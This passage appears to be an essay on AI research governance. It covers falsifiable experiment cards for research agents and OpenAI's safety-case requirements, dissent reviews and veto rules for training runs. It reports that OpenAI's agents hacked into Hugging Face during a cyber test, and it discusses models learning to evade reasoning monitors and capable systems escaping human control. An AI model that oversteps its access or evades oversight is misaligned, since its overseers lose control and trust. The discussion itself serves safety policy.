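Zhang and colleagues' agents also had to fill in an *experiment card* before each experiment, with the reason for the experiment, the result they expected and the outcome that would prove them wrong. They could not change these entries once the experiment had started. Afterwards they added the score, an analysis and the next open question to the card.

The cards contained reasons, but no reviewer had to be persuaded by them. An agent checked that the code matched the card and that the experiment followed the rules for fair comparison, such as leaving the test untouched. Recording a prediction therefore doesn't cause any direction to be rejected, provided that nobody uses the prediction to decide what goes ahead. A system may also be able to predict what will happen even when it can't explain why a direction is good.

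The team ran the procedure twice, with and without a program called kkanbu, which answers questions about research direction from a stored record of one researcher's preferences. With kkanbu, the agents recorded 20 of 27 completed experiments as having disproved their own hypothesis, compared with 19 of 27 without it. One experiment improved the score by 2.6 points, but the agents still marked its hypothesis as false because the prediction on its card was a gain of at least 3.

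Most of the expectations were wrong, but in each run four or five of the eleven lines of research beat their starting points by the team's own criterion, and two or three did by a stricter one. A panel that had approved experiments based on those expectations would have relied mostly on claims that turned out to be false.

The wrong predictions were still useful, because analysing the failed experiments led the agents to an explanation that anyone could follow. In the run without kkanbu, the agents trained a robot to copy an expert program. They tried making the robot's behaviour more consistent and giving it more capacity, but neither worked. When they analysed both failures, they found that the expert turned to avoid obstacles but had never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments, so the robot could not learn to. They changed the expert so that it braked and sidestepped,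 and trained the same robot again. It scored 90.96, about 12 points above its starting point and the best result of any trained robot in either run.

Predictions are a poor way to decide which systems to fund, though. Kkanbu's numerical predictions were routinely wrong even when its designs won. One of its designs, a filter that slows the robot when it is about to hit something, raised an already trained robot's score from 87.54 to 92.43. The team chose the filter's setting by its score on the same test, so the gain is probably a little too high. A laboratory that stopped funding a system because its numerical predictions were wrong might lose designs like this one.

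Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cards and the other fixed rules are enough to keep agents from chasing the score. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on kkanbu, because both runs used the cards and the team could compare them only with its memory of an earlier, looser system. A different researcher operated each run, and both runs were simulated. A system rewarded for correct predictions would also have a reason to make only easy ones, which these agents evidently did not do.

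### OpenAI's safety cases

The cost of research is a poor measure of its danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of cyber skills. A rule covering only the most expensive training runs might not have applied to that test. By August, OpenAI required its strictest security for any work involving cyber capabilities or Astra, its newest family of models, because it had determined that Astra might have a critical level of those capabilities.

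The next step was to demand written arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the term in almost the same way, as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI moves the demand earlier, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation, because new and complicated behaviour emerges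 at each level of capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. The documentation has to cover the model's training, the sealed environment it runs in and the monitoring. A second staff member then writes a dissent, which looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The leader of the run is accountable for the safety case in performance reviews.

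The dissent is a sensible defence against persuasive writing, since it gives readers a case against the run from someone whose job is to find one. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports another guideline, that the programs that grade a model during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitors that read it.

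The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. But *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. A selective requirement can spread this way because each incident gives a reason to extend it, while the projects it delays are harder to see than the incidents.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers, and that higher security standards caused significant costs and delays in its frontier research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that requirements such as safety cases slow its releases. In Leike's terms, the extra computation and engineering are a development tax and the delays are a time-to-deployment tax. Neither tax is evidence that the company turned down good research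 ideas.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but thinks that meeting all of them would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about arguments that work by listing risks, presumably because a list can't include a risk nobody has thought of. He would also give a veto to the board and to technical staff.

Requiring explanations only for dangerous choices also depends on recognising danger in advance. OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admits that perplexity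 figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the next level. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

### Showing that work is safe and showing that it is promising

OpenAI's documentation is about whether a run could do harm, and nobody has to explain why the run is a good idea. A laboratory that made the same distinction could fund idea 41 without understanding its merits, as long as it could show that carrying it out would not hurt anyone.

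If reviewers are not convinced by the research rationale for an idea, the team usually drops it, but if they are not convinced by the safety case, the team can often keep the idea and change the conditions under which it is tested. For example, when OpenAI paused many jobs in August until it could move them to more secure systems, it mostly lost time. Safety cases also concern sandboxes, permissions and alarms, which people designed and can explain even when they can't explain the model's choice.

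Some mistakes also do more harm than others, so the break-even rule needs a term for harm. Suppose that 100 projects look dangerous, that each is worth 5 more than its replacement, and that one of them would cause a loss of 1,000. Rejecting all 100 gives up at most 500 and avoids the loss, so the laboratory gains even though 99 of the rejections were mistakes. Thezvi similarly thinks some expected damage is acceptable if the possible damage is limited and the company pays for it, but he treats unlimited damage differently.

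For that reason the two questions call for different voting rules. If three independent reviewers would each wrongly veto a safe run 10% of the time, requiring all three to approve blocks 27% of safe runs, which may be acceptable if it catches the dangerous one. If each would back an odd but excellent idea 30% of the time, requiring all three to approve lets through only 3% of such ideas, while requiring just one lets through 66%. ARPA-E's directors did something like the latter when they favoured proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer. Real reviewers share opinions, so the actual gap would be smaller.

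The separation fails when an idea is dangerous because it works. Even if a sandbox contains the experiment, others could use the published method to make a pathogen more infectious or an AI system more capable. To judge such a direction, reviewers have to understand what success would lead to, and they may not be able to learn this from a system that can't explain its choice. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders make the related argument that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

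It also breaks down in safety research. If a laboratory plans to rely on a method to show that its next model is safe, then whether the method is promising and whether the model is safe are nearly the same question. A failed trial may not be survivable, and a recorded prediction about how a powerful model will behave may come true in every test and fail afterwards. Reviewers would be right to insist on reasons they can follow, but they would then have to reject every sound method that nobody could explain, because they couldn't use it as evidence.
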